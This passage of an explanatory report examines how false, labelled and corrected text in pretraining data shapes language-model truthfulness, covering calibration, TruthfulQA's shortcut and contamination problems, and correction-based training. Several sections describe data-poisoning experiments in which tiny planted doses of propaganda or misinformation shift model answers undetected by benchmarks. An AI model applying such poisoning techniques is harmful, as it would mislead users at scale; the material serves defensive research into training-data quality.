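# Negative and corrective examples in pretraining data, and what they do to the truthfulness of language models

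## What a model learns from false text in its training data

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. It learns to do this from a corpus, a very large collection of web pages, books, articles and forum threads. Much of any corpus is accurate, but it also contains superstitions, rumours, honest mistakes and outdated pages, along with refutations and questions that nobody can answer. Whoever assembles the corpus has to decide whether to delete this material, keep it with a label or correction, keep it unchanged, or deal with it in later stages of training. That decision depends on what a model learns from false text, which depends in turn on the quantity that training minimises.

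### The pretraining objective

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Software splits each document into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token given the tokens before it. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. For a document of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the loss is

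$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $p_\theta$ is the model's probability under parameters $\theta$. The loss is zero if the model gave every actual token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as the probability of an actual token approaches 0. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write the same objective over whole texts, as the average of $-\log \hat{p}(x)$ over texts $x$ drawn from the training distribution. Apart from the division by length the two forms agree, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

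Neither formula contains a term for truth. Suppose a phrase occurs 100 times in the corpus, followed 70 times by a popular error and 30 times by the correct statement. If the model gives the error probability $q$ and the correct statement $1-q$, its average loss at that point is $-0.7\log q - 0.3\log(1-q)$. This is lowest at $q = 0.7$, where the loss is about 0.61 with natural logarithms. A model that gave the error a probability of only 0.1 would be nearer the truth but would have a loss of about 1.64. Training therefore moves the model towards the proportions in which people write each statement, regardless of which is true.

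The example leaves out context. The model's probabilities depend on everything earlier in the document, so the model can lower its loss further by learning that the error tends to appear in one kind of text and the correct statement in another.

### One claim in four documents

In an invented example, the claim that the Orvane Tower is the tallest building in its country was true until 1987, when the taller Kessel Building opened.

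A travel blogger falsely writes in 2024 that the Orvane Tower is the tallest building in the country. This is plain false text, meaning a false claim with nothing near it to signal the error. Training a model on it raises the probability that the model assigns to the same sentence after similar words.

A fact-checker quotes the blogger's sentence, calls it false and gives the correct facts about the Kessel Building. The claim and its refutation together form a correction pair. A false sentence with only a marker in front identifying it as false is a labelled falsehood. In both cases the loss counts the tokens of the false sentence like any others, so the model is trained to produce the falsehood as well as the verdict on it. Whether the verdict determines what the model later asserts is an empirical question.

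Someone asks on a forum what day the Orvane Tower became the tallest building. Nobody knows, because the builders' records burned. Several people reply with confident dates, and one replies that no record survives. The guesses give a model practice in supplying a date, while the last reply gives it practice in abstention, or declining to answer. A related case is the false-premise question, such as "Why is the Orvane Tower still the tallest building?", which has no correct direct answer because it assumes something untrue.

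A 1962 reference page contains the same sentence the blogger wrote, but it was true when the page was written. Only the date shows that the page is now outdated, so if the date is missing, or if the software that extracts text from web pages drops it, neither a reader nor a model can tell.

The same sentence appears word for word in the blog, the fact-check and the reference page, so a program that evaluated sentences one at a time could not tell the three documents apart.

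### Base models and what comes after

A base model is one that has only been pretrained. Given a question, it continues the text in whatever way the corpus makes likely, which may be a correct answer, a wrong answer or more questions. Continued pretraining applies the same next-token loss to additional documents after the main run. Post-training is all the later work that turns a base model into an assistant. It includes fine-tuning, which in this report means further training on example answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model's answers are scored and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

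Kalai and colleagues list "garbage in, garbage out" as one cause of errors in base models, meaning that large corpora contain many factual errors and base models may reproduce them. They add that post-training reduces some of these errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

Pretraining a large model from scratch is expensive, so most experiments on false or corrective text use continued pretraining or fine-tuning. These experiments start with a model already trained on an enormous unlabelled corpus, and their results may not hold for a model trained on labelled text from the start.

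### Calibration

A truthful model should also be no surer than it has grounds to be. Calibration is agreement between the confidence a model gives to its answers and how often they are right: of 100 answers given at 80% confidence, 80 should be right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. An evaluator sorts $n$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence and computes

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

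where $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, $\mathrm{acc}$ is the share of them that are right and $\mathrm{conf}$ is their average confidence. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 80% confidence, of which 70 are right, and 100 at 60%, of which 60 are right. The error is half of 0.10 plus half of 0, or 0.05. A low figure does not make a model knowledgeable. One that answers two-way questions by tossing a coin, and reports 50% confidence each time, should score close to zero.

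Calibration comes in stricter and looser versions, which Kalai and colleagues explain with a weather forecaster. The loosest version requires the forecaster's average prediction to match the overall share of rainy days. A stricter one also requires a match on just the days when the forecast exceeded some threshold. The strictest requires that, for every value $t$, it rains on a fraction $t$ of the days with forecast $t$. Kalai and colleagues use a threshold version and show why pretraining tends to produce it. If a base model gave systematically too much or too little probability to the texts above the threshold, multiplying all those probabilities by one constant and renormalising would lower the loss, so the model would not yet be at a minimum. This fits the measurements they cite, in which GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement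 learning and less so afterwards.

However, this calibration is to the corpus. Kalai and colleagues assume for their proof that the training text contains no errors, and under that assumption a model that matches the corpus also matches the facts. But in the 70-to-30 example above, a model that has learned the proportions perfectly gives the popular error 70% confidence, even though that answer is always wrong.

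### TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), the standard test for popular errors of this kind, separates two reasons why a model might give a false answer. When asked for 1241 × 123, OpenAI's GPT-3 returned 14812, but the correct product is 152,643. It had not learned multiplication well enough from its training text, and a better fit to that text should help. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. A better fit makes this error more likely, because people often write that sentence. The paper uses the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that has high likelihood under the training distribution.

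Lin, Hilton and Evans wrote the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, which cover 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies, and gave each one true and false reference answers. They began with questions that some people would get wrong, tried them on the largest GPT-3 and dropped those that it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used that experience to write 380 more, which they did not test. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so a model that said "No comment" to everything would have scored 100% for truthfulness. Human graders therefore also recorded whether each answer was informative.

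The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant. The gap was wider for answers that were both true and informative, at 21% compared with 87%. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones of the same family. The largest GPT-Neo/J model, for instance, was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller.

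Lin and colleagues found evidence that odd phrasing did not explain why larger models scored worse. When they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia of the same form, larger models did better than smaller ones. Paraphrasing the original questions changed the scores little. GPT-Neo/J's scores fell as model size increased, as GPT-3's did, though nobody had selected questions against GPT-Neo/J. Lin and colleagues conceded that they could not so easily rule out weaknesses tied to the meaning of the questions.

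Recent models no longer show the downward trend with size. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Lin, Chua and Evans, 2025) reports that their scores seem to rise with scale, even for base models, but leaves open whether this holds for free-form answers under rigorous grading. It also reports that base models score well below chat models of similar general ability, and takes this as a sign that post-training accounts for much of the difference. Models still learn to imitate false text, but a model that knows more and uses context better does not have to repeat the most common statement.

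### What the benchmark scores measure

Free-form answers take a lot of work to grade, and much of the literature reports multiple-choice scores instead. *No One Size Fits All* (2026) gives the two usual definitions. In MC1, the model is given four or five options, one of which is true. The option to which it assigns the highest probability counts as its answer, and the score is its accuracy. In MC2, several options can be true, and the score is the share of the total probability that the model assigns to them.

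Both depend on the wording of the options, which can reveal the true answer. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Alex Turner (writing as TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% on the multiple-choice version without access to the question. Many of the false options were paraphrases of one another, so a test-taker could discard them and choose the one that differed. The benchmark's creators responded with a version that pairs one true answer with one false one, but the options alone can still reveal which is true. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model on only the answer options from half of the new test set, and it picked the true answer 83% of the time on the other half.

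That result does not show what the model had picked up on. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) used a much cruder method, a logistic regression on six surface features of the answer: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, how many words it has, their average length, and how varied they are. On the 790 pairs of the new version, this classifier separated true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random true answer above a random false one, was 0.715, where chance is 0.5. Most of the signal came from negation, and without the negation features the AUC fell to 0.592. According to the paper's project page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones.

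Part of this is natural, as Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge, because the right answer to a question about a misconception often begins with "No". That explanation applies less to other benchmarks. The AUC was 0.973 on HaluEval QA, a test for invented answers, largely because its false answers average 11.2 words and its true ones 2.3. It was 0.821 on MedHallu, a medical counterpart, and there was also a clear signal in the fact-checking dataset FEVER.

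The same authors then tested whether classifiers trained on TruthfulQA learn these cues. They trained classifiers on the internal representations of nine language and embedding models and tested them on 131 new question pairs in which the false answer had the negation, hedging and extra length. The classifier built on Llama-3.2-3B scored 26.7%, far below chance. It scored 45.0% when trained on a cleaned subset of 476 pairs, which left out the pairs whose style most gave away the answer. Five of the nine classifiers improved significantly. On questions written without regard to style, the choice of training set made no significant difference. The cleaned subset lowers the six-feature AUC to 0.528, but a low AUC rules out only the cues that these features capture.

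TruthfulQA also has a contamination problem. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) searched the web for items from 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and found 47% of TruthfulQA's questions posted together with their answers. Their tool misses many items that human searchers find, so the true share may well be higher. Across the benchmarks, models tended to score better on items that were online.

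This evidence does not prove that language models get their scores from shortcuts. *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (Balepur and Rudinger, 2024) tested 12 models on commonsense questions and found no sign that they relied on the options alone when they were also given the question. Lin, Chua and Evans found that nearly all models did better with two options than with the original set, which would be unexpected if they were exploiting paraphrases, and concluded that earlier results are probably valid. That conclusion seems fair for ranking general-purpose models.

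Experiments on corrective text are more likely to produce misleading benchmark scores. Sentences in fact-checks often begin with a denial, so a model trained on many of them could come to favour answers that open with "No", and its TruthfulQA score could rise without any gain in knowledge. A web corpus may also contain the benchmark's questions and answers, so choosing which pages to keep can change the score directly. Free-form answers checked against a reference are less affected by the bias towards "No" than multiple choice is, since there are no options to compare. A gain that appears only in MC1 or MC2, TruthfulQA's multiple-choice scores, is weak evidence that a model has become more truthful.

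### Four positions

Those who would remove false text argue that a model is less likely to repeat claims that were not in its training data. Those who would keep it with labels or corrections argue that a model needs examples of errors to recognise them, and that marking a claim as false lets the model learn the claim and its falsity together. Others would keep the text unlabelled because models learn to distinguish much of the false text from the true without labels, possibly through a linear truth encoding, a direction in their internal activations that separates true statements from false ones. A fourth group would rely on post-training for truthfulness, partly because a model trained on an error-free corpus would still make errors. Experiments could resolve much of this disagreement. They could test whether a label changes what a model asserts, or whether the model learns the claim but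 not the label. They could also test whether enough accurate corrections can be collected for pretraining, whether automated filters remove falsehoods or mostly informal prose, and whether any of these treatments makes a model's confidence a better indicator of whether it is right.

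## The case for removing false text

The main argument for removing false text follows from the pretraining loss. If a model learns how often people write each answer, deleting false answers from the corpus can make the true ones more probable. This works even if the model learns nothing from labels that mark text as false, and it leaves less to correct in later training. False text may also take up capacity that the model could use for facts.

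### Frequency matching

Suppose that 100 documents answer the same question in similar words, 70 of them truly and 30 with one popular falsehood. With no other clue from the context, a model that reproduces these proportions, which is called frequency matching, gives the true answer a probability of 0.70. If the builder deletes 20 of the false documents, 80 remain, and the probability rises to 70/80, or 0.875. Someone who sampled many answers from the model would see the falsehood about 12 times in 100 instead of 30. In general, with $T$ true documents and $F$ false ones,

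$$p(\text{true}) = \frac{T}{T+F}.$$

Deletion achieves less when the falsehood is the more common answer. With 30 true documents and 70 false ones, deleting 20 of the false ones raises the probability of the true answer from 0.30 to 0.375. A model set to always give its most probable answer would still repeat the falsehood, and the builder would have to delete more than 40 of the false documents before it gave the true answer.

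Deletion also has to be selective. A program that discards two-thirds of both the true and the false documents leaves the probability at 0.70. This matters in practice because quality filters, which score documents and discard those with low scores, do not measure truth directly.

### How closely models follow the counts

A real model may not match the frequencies exactly. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, pretrained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that appeared with both correct and incorrect solutions. The usual test in such work compares the correct solution with one wrong solution, which is misleading if the errors take many forms. A model that gave the correct solution a probability of 0.5, and spread the other 0.5 over ten wrong ones, would pass every comparison without favouring the truth at all. Krestnikov therefore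 added up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions that the error generator could have produced:

$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}.$$

If each problem appears once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one, a frequency-matching model has a share of exactly 0.5.

The result depended on the kind of error. When the incorrect solutions all followed one false rule, a model with 86 million parameters gave them as much weight as their number would suggest. The correct solution had a share of 48.8%, and Krestnikov attributed the small shortfall from 50% to the length of the solutions. The model gave random errors less weight than their number would suggest. The correct solution's share was 59.0% when the errors were random, and 36.1% when there were four random errors for each correct solution, compared with the 20% that frequency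 matching predicts.

The consistent falsehood also benefited from being in the majority. When false solutions outnumbered correct ones by 60 to 40, the false solution had the higher probability in 72% of pairs, and at 80 to 20 it did so in 90%. (These figures count pairs, so they are not themselves probabilities.)

Popular misconceptions are more like the consistent rule than the random errors, because many people repeat the same misconception. A builder therefore has more reason to delete widely copied falsehoods than isolated mistakes. The evidence for this is thin. It comes from a single-author preprint about artificial problems, and Krestnikov has withdrawn three claims from the first version. One consistent rule of a different design also did slightly worse than the correct solution, and Krestnikov has not tested an explanation for this.

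The source of a claim can also matter. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Formality is Favored* with LLaMA2-7B, an open model from Meta. They wrote biographies of 1,000 invented people and gave each person two conflicting sets of facts, one in each of two styles, with five biographies per style. They then continued pretraining the model on these biographies, which they call fine-tuning. A model that matched the frequency of claims would favor each version equally. LLaMA2-7B gave the newspaper version a higher probability than the novel version in 63.9% of tests, and a higher probability than the social media version in 60.7%. Between newspapers and scientific reports, the split was almost even, at 50.3%.

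Li and colleagues attributed some biographies to two groups of invented newspapers and varied how often other documents agreed with each group. They then tested the model on people about whom the groups disagreed, with one biography on each side. The model split about evenly when both groups had equal support elsewhere, but when one group had agreed with the majority more often, the model favoured that group's version. A falsehood in a polished news article may therefore do more damage than the same falsehood in a misspelled forum post, and a simple count of documents will not show the difference.

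### Small doses in a large corpus

The dose of false text is the number or share of training documents or tokens that contain it. A tiny share of a corpus can be most of its text on a narrow question, so even a low dose may be harmful.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, measured the effect in models pretrained from scratch. They wrote short questions and answers that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and mixed 40 of them into web text for each pair of companies. The planted text made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. They used 20 unseen questions to check how often the model gave a higher probability to the answer that favoured the company favoured in the planted text. They repeated this check after fine-tuning the models on general chat and safety examples without planted text.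 The table gives the results for the smallest and largest models, averaged over three pairs of companies.

| Model | Stage | No planted text | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million parameters | Base model | 55.3% | 58.3% | 64.8% | 73.9% |
| 65 million parameters | After fine-tuning | 56.5% | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| 1.3 billion parameters | Base model | 52.5% | 63.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
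| 1.3 billion parameters | After fine-tuning | 51.3% | 53.6% | 54.6% | 54.0% |

The larger base model moved by 11.2 percentage points at the lowest dose, which was only about 520,000 of its roughly 52 billion training tokens.

The larger model's results also suggest that partial removal does little. Deleting nine-tenths of the planted text, which is equivalent to going from the highest dose to the middle one, would have lowered the base model's score by only 0.3 points. Deleting 99% would still have left more than half of the effect, probably because the rest of the corpus contained little that contradicted the planted comparisons. Each deletion should have more effect where true answers are plentiful, as in the 70-to-30 example. The planted claims were also closer to advertising than to checkable falsehoods, so the experiment shows how repetition shifts a preference and is only indirect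 evidence of how it shifts a factual answer.

A medical study found an effect at the same minimum share. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, Alber and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, 2025) put medical misinformation into 0.001% of a model's training data, and harmful completions rose by 4.8%. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that this meant one million tokens of vaccine misinformation out of 100 billion, or about 2,000 articles, in The Pile, a widely used training corpus. The model's scores on standard language benchmarks did not change, so a builder who relied on them would have had no warning. This is a reason to look for such text before training.

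### When new text contradicts what a model knows

Continued pretraining raises a slightly different problem, because the model has usually been trained on the correct answer already. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, tested whether false text can displace it. They paired well-established facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France, with plausible false answers, such as Marseille, and wrote both versions in several styles, from forum posts to encyclopedia entries. They then trained four Qwen2.5 models, open models from Alibaba with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on different mixtures of the two.

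When 10% of the training examples were false, the models gave the planted answer 5–9% of the time. This rose to 27–33% when half the examples were false, and to more than 55% for every model size when 90% or 100% were. Typically 25–35% of answers matched neither the planted answer nor the correct one. Among the remaining answers, the planted one made up roughly 7–14% when 10% of the examples were false and 36–51% when half were, close to the share of false examples in the training text. Earlier knowledge of the right answer seems to have done little to protect the models.

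Models often kept the correct answer through many training steps and then switched answers within a short stretch. When all the examples were false, a shift appeared after about 1,000 of the 12,000 steps.

These doses are far higher than in a normal corpus. The training text consisted of statements about 52 items, with no ordinary documents mixed in, and after long training some models fell into repetitive loops when asked to justify their answers. The experiment is therefore better evidence about proportions than about how much false text is tolerable in a large corpus. It also gives another reason to distrust benchmark scores, because the poisoned models had learned false answers to simple questions, yet six of eight comparisons with the unpoisoned models on TruthfulQA and a second alignment test showed no significant change.

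### From false answers to later decisions

A model that gives a false answer to a direct question may not use that answer elsewhere. Tian and Rizoiu (2026) examined this in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, using eight models with 0.5 to 48 billion parameters. They continued each model's training on text that included 1,000 statements of a false capital for each target country, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". Matched control models received the true capitals in the same positions. In direct comparisons of the true and false capitals, the models trained on false capitals gave the false one the higher probability in 95.8–100% of cases.

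They then used the models' answers in a game. Each board shows eight cities, and a fixed program must pick the capital of a given country using only the model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions. Each question asks whether the capital is one of four named cities. The program picks the city that best fits the answers, and it still picks correctly if one answer is wrong. It picked the false capital on only 2.7–21.3% of boards, 1.7–14.4 percentage points more often than with the control models.

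The program's tolerance for error explains only part of this gap. When a single question distinguished the true capital from the false one, the smallest model gave the answer consistent with the false capital on 42.4% of boards, far below its 100% on direct comparisons.

The false text did more harm than the small shift towards the false capital suggests. Overall accuracy in the game fell in all eight models, by 3.3–26.4 points. For Google's Gemma-2-9B, it fell from 88.1% to 61.7%, although picks of the false capital rose by only 10.3 points. Some of the model's answers fitted the true capital and others the false one, and such a mixture can lead the program to a third city.

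A model can also pass the direct test after its preference for the true answer has nearly disappeared. At a dose of 500 statements, the smallest Qwen2.5 model still gave the true capital the higher probability in 15 of 33 cases, but the true capital's average advantage in those cases had shrunk from 18.4 to 0.15 in log-probability per token. Broad tests can miss the damage too. In a separate experiment with false capitals, a model's accuracy on MMLU, a benchmark of questions from 57 subjects, was only 0.31 points lower than after truthful training, a difference that was not statistically significant.

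Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation, from Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. The posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had actually taken legal action against 183 people over fire-related matters and charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. The researchers continued training a Qwen3.5 model on text that included 100 passages from the posts, which made up 1.76% of the training tokens, and asked it for summaries and briefings about the fires. 15 of its 36 answers presented arson arrests as fact, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected versions of the posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only seven of the 15 false answers contained the number 183. Searching the corpus for the false figure alone could therefore leave most of the problem, since a rewritten post that gave the true count of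 24 but used the words "arrests for arson" also taught the model the false story.

The same researchers tried to undo the false training about capitals. Further training on text that left out the target countries did not help, and answers that began with the false city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on the true statements restored the direct answers, and models that had seen false capitals in place of true ones then favoured the true capital in 96.4–100% of comparisons. But in the game, their accuracy was 10.8%, below the 12.5% expected from chance, while control models with the same corrective training reached 88.4%.

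This result supports prevention over later repair, but it rests on three runs of a single model. The damage was also much smaller when the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones, as they usually do on the web. In that case, accuracy in the game fell from 88.8% before correction to 82.7% after it.

### Repeating reliable sources

A builder can also change the proportions by repeating documents from reliable sources (upsampling) instead of deleting false ones. In the 70-to-30 example, including each true document three times gives 210 true documents and 30 false ones, so the probability of the true answer is again 0.875.

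In practice the builder knows which sources are usually accurate, but not which documents are true. Suppose 40 of the true documents and 2 of the false ones come from the usually accurate sources. Including those 42 documents three times each gives 150 true copies and 34 false ones, and raises the probability from 0.70 to about 0.82. The two false documents from those sources now also appear three times each. Upsampling helps only if the chosen sources are more accurate on the question than the corpus as a whole, and it can lower the probability where a respected source is wrong or out of date.

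The policy became established because nobody can check trillions of tokens by hand. *Factuality of Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes two early versions. In 2020, Brown and colleagues kept only the part of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, that resembled high-quality reference texts. In 2023, Touvron and colleagues upsampled the most reliable sources to strengthen a model's factual knowledge and reduce invented answers. Such sources are often a small part of a corpus. Wikipedia accounts for 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open corpus, according to Graf and colleagues.

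Builders now apply the same idea to individual documents. Graf and colleagues describe classifiers that score each document, typically on its resemblance to Wikipedia or its educational value. Builders then use the scores to discard documents or weight them. Weighting is milder, since a true but badly written page stays in the corpus and counts for less. However, both methods use the scores as a proxy for accuracy.

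### Learning to reject falsehoods

The main objection to removing false text is that a model trained without any has not learned to reject falsehoods. Its users will still repeat rumours and ask questions with false premises.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) gives a reason why exposure to false text might help. The paper uses news articles in which annotators had marked each event as real or not. Among the events with a definite label, 2.09% were marked false. If these had been spread at random, two events from the same article would both have been false about 0.044% of the time, but the actual figure was 0.09%, about twice as high. One false statement is thus a sign that others may follow, and a model can lower its loss by tracking whether the current document is reliable. If a builder deletes all the false documents, the model gains nothing by learning this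 distinction. The evidence is indirect because labels of this kind record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that something did not happen would count as false.

Supporters of removal can reply that a model can learn to reject falsehoods later, from far less data. A model that has learned that the Kessel Building is the tallest in the country already has the fact it needs to contradict a claim about the Orvane Tower. Later training would have to teach it to make such corrections, but not teach it every fact again. Any real filter will also leave some false text in the training data, as in the 70-to-30 example, where ten false documents remained after the deletion.

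The experiments only partly support this reply. In the 1.3-billion-parameter models of Graf and colleagues, fine-tuning on unrelated examples cut the effect of the highest dose from 19.0 points to 2.6, so a short period of later training can greatly reduce the influence of false text. But a model whose planted preference has been weakened may still fail to recognise a new falsehood, and the failed repairs in the capitals game show that a model can regain the right answer without being able to use it.

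A direct test would pretrain one model on a filtered corpus and another on the full one, give both the same small set of corrections, and then present them with false claims that neither had seen. The dose experiments by Graf, Churina, Tian and their colleagues add false text to the training data, and none of them measures the effect of removing false text that a corpus already contains.

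## The case for including falsehoods with labels or corrections

Deleting a document that makes a false claim also removes useful information. The document may contain accurate facts about other things, and it shows how people word the claim and argue for it, which a model needs to learn in order to answer someone who repeats it. Those who favour labelling would keep the document and add a signal that the claim is wrong.

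The signal that a claim is false may be a correction after it, a marker that interrupts the mistake as soon as it occurs, or a tag in front of the whole document. Researchers have tried all three, though mostly for purposes other than truthfulness.

### Correction pairs

Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, propose fine-tuning a model on false claims paired with their corrections, mixed into a larger amount of truthful material. They call this model immunization, after psychology research in which weakened forms of a persuasive attack made people more resistant to it.

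One argument for showing falsehoods to a model is that misinformation has a recognisable style. Its features include hedges such as "some experts believe", questions built on a false premise, invented citations, alarm in place of evidence, fringe views presented as equal to mainstream ones, and suggestions that one event caused another because it came first. Deleting a particular false claim leaves these patterns in the corpus. A model may then answer a plain factual question correctly but still accept the falsehood when a prompt presents it persuasively.

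The method involves four design choices. The first is the dose, meaning the share of fine-tuning tokens that comes from the false claims and their corrections. The recommended dose is 5–10%, because a smaller one may have no effect and a larger one may teach the model to produce misinformation. The second is labelling every claim explicitly as false and attaching a correction. The third is quarantine, which means storing the false claims apart from all other data, with a record of where each came from, who checked it and how the trainers used it, so that nobody later mistakes one for a fact. The fourth is diversity, which means the claims should cover many subjects, languages and styles, since health claims alone would not prepare a model for political ones.

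To test the method, Raza and colleagues mixed 1,611 fact-checked false claims about politics, health and science with 30,609 truthful question-answer pairs from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. The false claims made up 5% of the examples, though their share of the tokens may have been different. The researchers fine-tuned four small chat models on the mixture, then measured each model's accuracy on TruthfulQA and the share of 200 new false claims it rejected.

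| Model | TruthfulQA before | TruthfulQA after | Claims rejected before | Claims rejected after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters) | 38.2% | 47.6% | 41.5% | 68.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 35.1% | 48.3% | 43.0% | 74.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.3% | 55.8% | 47.5% | 79.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.7% | 58.2% | 51.0% | 82.5% |
| Average | 40.1% | 52.5% | 45.8% | 76.0% |

Scores on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, fell by an average of only 0.5 points. With Mistral-7B, the researchers also varied the dose.

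| Dose | TruthfulQA | Claims rejected | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no fine-tuning) | 42.3% | 47.5% | 58.4% |
| 2% | 47.8% | 64.5% | 58.2% |
| 5% | 55.8% | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| 10% | 57.2% | 83.5% | 57.1% |
| 20% | 56.8% | 85.0% | 55.2% |

A 5% dose gave most of the benefit. Raising the dose from 10% to 20% increased rejections by 1.5 points but lowered the TruthfulQA score slightly and the MMLU score by another 1.9 points.

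These gains are large, but the experiment has no control trained on truthful data alone. The "before" scores and the 0% row both come from the original chat models, so fine-tuning on the SQuAD pairs could account for some of the improvement. Scores rose between the 2% and 10% doses, which suggests that the claims and corrections had an effect of their own. But a higher dose adds both falsehoods and corrections. Separating their effects would require fine-tuning another copy on the corrections alone, rewritten as plain statements of fact.

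Another problem with the rejection score is that a model could have scored 100% by learning to call every claim false, because all the claims in the fine-tuning data and all 200 in the test were false. The same habit could raise the TruthfulQA score, since true answers on that benchmark open with a negation more often than false ones do. Raza and colleagues acknowledge that immunization might make models refuse legitimate queries, but leave this for later work.

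A test across subjects leaves the same doubt. After training only on health claims, a model rejected 84.2% of new false health claims, 68.5% of false scientific claims and 61.8% of false political claims. Raza and colleagues interpret this as partial transfer of a learned pattern. They may well be right, since the untuned models rejected only 41.5–51.0% of claims overall. However, there are no untuned scores for each subject, and a general habit of rejecting claims would also carry over from health to politics. Raza and colleagues describe their argument as primarily conceptual.

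### Mistakes followed at once by their correction

In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) pretrained models from scratch on data containing mistakes and corrections, rather than fine-tuning an existing model. They used a program to generate school-style maths problems, so they could control every error.

Each problem defines quantities in terms of one another, so the solver has to compute a quantity's inputs before the quantity itself. The most common mistake is to start on a quantity too early. Before each step of a solution, the program therefore inserted, with probability $r$, the opening words of a step that was not yet possible, followed by a marker meaning "go back". It repeated the draw after each insertion, so an average of about $r/(1-r)$ mistakes came before each correct step, or about one at $r = 0.5$.

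All the models were trained on the same number of tokens, so those trained on mistakes were given fewer problems, but they still did better. The hardest problems in one test required 23 operations, while no training problem required more than 15. A model trained on clean solutions solved 78% of the 23-operation problems, compared with 84% at $r = 0.05$, 92% at $r = 0.2$ and 94% at $r = 0.5$.

At $r = 0.2$, these models went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average, even though the loss counted the tokens of the mistakes too. This may be because each valid step was still more probable than any invalid one. For example, if two next steps are valid and eight are not, then at $r = 0.5$ each valid step has a probability of 0.25 and each invalid one about 0.06, so a model that chooses the most probable step will choose a valid one. Excluding the mistakes from the loss made little difference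 to accuracy.

This protection depends on the errors being scattered. If the whole 0.5 fell on a single wrong step, that step would be the most probable. A popular misconception, like Krestnikov's consistent false rule, concentrates the error this way.

The experiment also bears on when to teach correction. Models trained only on error-free solutions already had information about their mistakes in their internal activations. A small classifier could use these activations to tell with 99% accuracy whether a quantity was ready to compute. But having the model go back and retry whenever the classifier detected an error raised the model's accuracy only from 78% to 80%.

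Fine-tuning with LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small set of added parameters, also failed to teach correction. With mistakes at $r = 0.2$, accuracy on the same problems was between 63% and 79%, depending on the settings. Updating all the parameters reached 88% but required as many tokens as the original pretraining. Ye and colleagues concluded that mistakes and corrections belong in pretraining. Their evidence is strongest against fine-tuning that uses little compute, since full retraining did teach the skill.

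Published text rarely contains mistakes of this kind, because writers delete them. The researchers therefore tried an easy substitute. They took the name of a quantity from a later step, inserted it too early and added the marker. Some of the resulting steps were valid, because the quantity was already computable. At $r = 0.2$, the substitute gave 91% accuracy, almost as good as real mistakes. At $r = 0.5$, accuracy fell to 61%, far below the result of clean training. Wrongly marked steps may explain the drop. If so, labeling falsehoods automatically could cause similar harm, because some of the labels will be wrong.

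These results are hard to extend to factual claims. The marker interrupts each mistake before the value appears, so the model never reads a complete false statement. The problem also contains all the information needed to see that the step is premature, whereas nothing in the travel blogger's post about the Orvane Tower shows that the Kessel Building is taller.

### What a tag teaches

Writing a correction for every false claim takes a lot of work. Tagging takes less, because one tag covers a whole document and the builder often already has the information needed, such as the web address. Training on documents with such tags is called conditional pretraining.

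The builder puts a tag $c$, such as "reliable" or the name of a website, in front of each document. The model then predicts the document's tokens as usual, but with the tag in view:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid c, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

If documents with different tags tend to continue differently, the model can lower its loss by using the tag. It therefore learns $p(\text{text} \mid \text{tag})$, a separate distribution for each kind of document. At inference, a developer puts the preferred tag before the prompt, and the model continues the text like documents with that tag.

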